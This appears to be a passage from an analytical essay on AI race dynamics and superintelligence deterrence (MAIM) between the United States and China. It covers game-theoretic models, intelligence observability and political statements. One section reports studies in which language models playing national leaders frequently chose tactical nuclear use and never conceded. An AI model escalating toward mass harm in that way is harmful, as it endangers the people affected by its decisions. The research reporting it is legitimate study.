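In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney restates MAIM as three premises. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and estimates how likely each premise is if the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Estimate | Does the state have to be one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligent AI | 70% | No, but the few people who decide must share the belief |
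| China then attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Not for cyberattacks, which one agency could carry out. Missile strikes need leaders who will risk war |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | No, but its leaders must fear the war or the voters |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes in judgement, since estimating every premise at 80% would give 51% and at 50% would give 12.5%.

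Delaney defines losing nearly all power as either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. The Chinese state could survive either one, under other rulers or with less influence. The first premise is therefore about a fear of losing the regime or the country's status, which differs from the fear of the state's death in the organism argument. Fear of losing status can still be powerful, as it was for Japan's leaders, who went to war over it in 1941. Delaney also sees reasons why Chinese officials might not fear either loss. More influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligent AI might fail to disable every nuclear weapon.

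Delaney supports the second premise mainly by arguing that most countries put their sovereignty first and will take large risks to keep it. This is close to claim (d), that a state will accept catastrophic risk to preserve itself. However, a commitment problem of the kind that leads to preventive war would be enough to support the premise. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could enforce that promise once the United States had such an advantage. Party leaders who feared for their own positions would reason the same way.

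Other considerations make an attack less likely. China might expect to catch up quickly by stealing or copying American models. The United States could also enlarge its projects gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, but think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did in 1962, if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself faster and faster.

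The third premise depends on American citizens restraining their government. Delaney expects the United States to back down because the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because American leaders will still have to answer to voters. A defender of the organism view could reply that backing down would not threaten American survival, so a survival-seeking state would do it too. That is true only if American leaders trust China not to race ahead afterwards. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange.

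He also acknowledges treating both countries as unified actors. He considers this somewhat accurate for China, but in the United States private companies make many of the key decisions. He expects the US government to take more control if China attacks, which is plausible, but by then the companies' choices would already have helped cause the crisis.

### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises the case for an American race to superintelligence using that case's own assumptions. These are that the first state to build superintelligent AI will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

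If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or China expected to win. People who favour racing already assume that China understands the stakes. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous amounts of electricity and chips. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

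A decisive advantage also implies that AI improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And an AI that could defeat foreign armies would give whoever ran it the same power over people at home, which Katzke and Futerman expect to endanger American democracy. This concentration of power is also a problem for treating the state as one actor, because a race that is bad for the country could appeal to the president, general or company director who would control the AI.

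They do not claim that states would value humanity's survival for its own sake. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligent AI. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build it, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers those two outcomes equally bad would build, because 10% is the lower risk.

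The state's citizens might choose differently. If China also ran a 10% risk of losing control, holding back would mean a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. People who thought foreign dominance less than about 44% as bad as extinction would prefer to hold back. Whether states act like organisms therefore affects the predicted choice, although a leader who expected to die under foreign rule would choose the same as an organism-like state.

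Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The table gives their illustrative scores for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If it scored more than 10, the state should race whatever its rival did. The argument shows that the assumptions made by advocates of racing don't rule out cooperation, but the likelihood of cooperation depends on scores that nobody has measured.

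In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two self-interested states for which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think losing control of the AI would be bad enough, both pause. If they think it less bad and are almost level, both race. If one is far ahead, it may pause while the weaker state gambles on overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues deliberately let a catastrophe count as worse than subjection to a rival. A state that cared only about its own existence could not make that distinction, so it would race in more situations than a government that also cared about its people.

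*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of catastrophe may restrain an AI race less than it restrains nuclear war. In a nuclear standoff, a state survives if it waits and suffers retaliation if it attacks. In an AI race, a state that waits may be dominated if the leader succeeds or ruined if the leader loses control of its AI, and it has no means of retaliating. MAIM is an attempt to create a way to punish states that race ahead.

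### Seeing how far the rival has got

The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if the rival notices the project in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China could do this reliably. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to track, or in a dozen laboratories at once. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the rival may treat the spying itself as hostile.

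Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that an intelligence service would detect this four times out of five but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival was not close. About 70% of its alarms would then be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate danger, and would still miss one real threat in five.

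Better defences against hackers might also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to bomb them. It also predicts that sabotage would at best slow AI progress, not stop it for good.

### A war that leaves survivors

People who discuss AI risk in online forums sometimes argue that a state could rationally prefer nuclear war to losing the race. They reason that a state that expects to lose, and to lose everything as a result, should threaten war to impose a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, because even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave some people alive.

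This argument holds even if states do not behave like organisms. Suppose an ultimatum carried a 30% risk of a nuclear war that would kill half the population, an average loss of 15% of people. If the ultimatum were sure to stop the rival, it would save lives on average whenever the rival's AI had more than a 15% chance of killing everyone. A government that gave full weight to every citizen's life could therefore accept the risk of war.

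The ultimatum is harder to justify if it might not work. With an even chance of success, the threat would be justified only if the AI were more than 30% likely to kill everyone. With a one in ten chance, no level of danger from the AI would justify it. Opponents in the same discussions argue that bombing usually hardens a country's resolve, and that a large country would rebuild its project as a wartime priority. If they are right, the chance of success may well be as low as one in ten. A severe nuclear winter would also weaken the assumption that many people would survive.

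If the danger is foreign dominance rather than extinction, the argument does rely on claim (c). Most people would survive dominance, so a government that chose nuclear war to prevent it would be valuing independence, or its own position, more than their lives.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since real cases are lacking, some researchers have had large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, play the leaders of imaginary or real countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each of 329 turns, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

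The table gives the share of games in which each model went at least that far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Real leaders have made concessions, as Khrushchev did in 1962 and Hácha did in 1939, when he signed away his country.

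Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, obtained much lower rates by asking separate questions instead of running a game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in which the decision-maker was a real country, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, and a strike in under 2%.

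One of their experiments comes close to testing claim (d). They added one sentence saying the crisis endangered the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This clearly increased nuclear recommendations in only three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. The two sentences always appeared together, so the effect of the threat to survival alone is unknown. The choice of country mattered more. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. When asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

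These results are weak evidence about real states. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, at least 99% of each model's answers were no. The countries considered included South Africa, which did build nuclear weapons. The models may have been repeating what people write about the subject rather than predicting what a threatened government would do, and the study had no human answers for comparison. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says it does not aim to show that models behave like states or their leaders.

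Such studies have a more basic problem as tests of whether states are agents. A model playing or advising a country reads a single description of the country's interests and gives a single answer. No ministry disagrees with it, no general refuses its orders, and no voter or rival can remove it. The simulated country acts as one agent because the researchers designed it that way. A real test would give several models separate offices and private interests, let them decide by an agreed procedure, and compare the result with that of a single model in the same crisis. Another test would change only what happens to the leader after a defeat. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran either test.

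### Washington and Beijing

US President Donald Trump has treated superintelligence as something to be won. On 13 September 2026, he told reporters in Ireland that critics were warning of "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he expected winning the AI race to help with the risks.

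Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). He also rejected international control as a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). As a result, a writer who uses the phrase in an American document does not necessarily mean AI far beyond human ability.

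Before then hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026)). After the summit he refused to put "brakes" on AI, likened fears about it to hoaxes, and ruled out cooperation with China, saying the United States was "leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

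Trump evidently thinks that losing to China would be serious. But he dismisses the danger of losing control of AI, which is half of the threat in MAIM, and he does not say that Chinese AI might end the United States. He also does not speak for everyone who matters. In the same month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies closest to building such systems, publicly supported slowing down, as did some members of Congress.

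Public opinion is further from the president's position. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned the poll, though Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result. Claim (b) predicts this kind of gap between a state's goals and its citizens' goals, but the president's own opinions explain it at least as well.

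China should be more frightened than the United States if Trump is right about who is ahead. Its foreign ministry said on 26 September that it "attaches importance" to his new term for AI, "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). One would not expect this response from a government that thought its rival was about to build something that would destroy it. But diplomats are usually polite, and a government that planned covert sabotage would have good reason to say nothing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Arnold notes that Chinese laboratories usually describe their ambitions as part of a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some firms are more explicit. The head of Alibaba announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion,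 but a company's plan is weak evidence of what the Communist Party's leaders fear.

### Applying the four claims

Claim (a), that a state has goals, fits both countries loosely, since each government wants to lead in AI. It fits the United States less well on how fast to develop AI, because the president disagrees with many of the people building it. The evidence for (b) is the gap between Trump's position and public opinion in polls. Neither government has yet faced a choice over AI that would show whether it puts the state above its people, or would accept catastrophe to preserve the state, so the support for (c) and (d) comes from the analogy with organisms and from earlier crises.

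| Prediction | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Each side will spy on the other's AI projects | Evidence. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and states routinely spy on rivals' technology |
| A state that is behind will try covert sabotage | Some evidence. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate |
| Officials will accept a large risk of losing control rather than fall behind | Some evidence, from Trump's statements, although he doubts that the risk exists |
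| A state will bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres | Mostly inference from theories of preventive war, which apply to frightened leaders as well as to survival-seeking states |
| A state will choose nuclear war over permanent inferiority | Mainly the analogy. Leaders have run nuclear risks over rank and influence, but none has chosen the war |
| The threatened leader in the race will back down | Some evidence. Khrushchev did in 1962, but he got something in return |

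Predictions that a state will act to defend its existence are best supported for low-level escalation, such as a cyberattack, where mistakes do less harm and one agency can act alone. They are least supported for high-level escalation, such as a missile strike, where generals, ministers and party leaders would all have to go along with a decision that might kill them. A forecaster who gives both the same probability because "China will defend its existence" overlooks this difference by treating China as a single organism.
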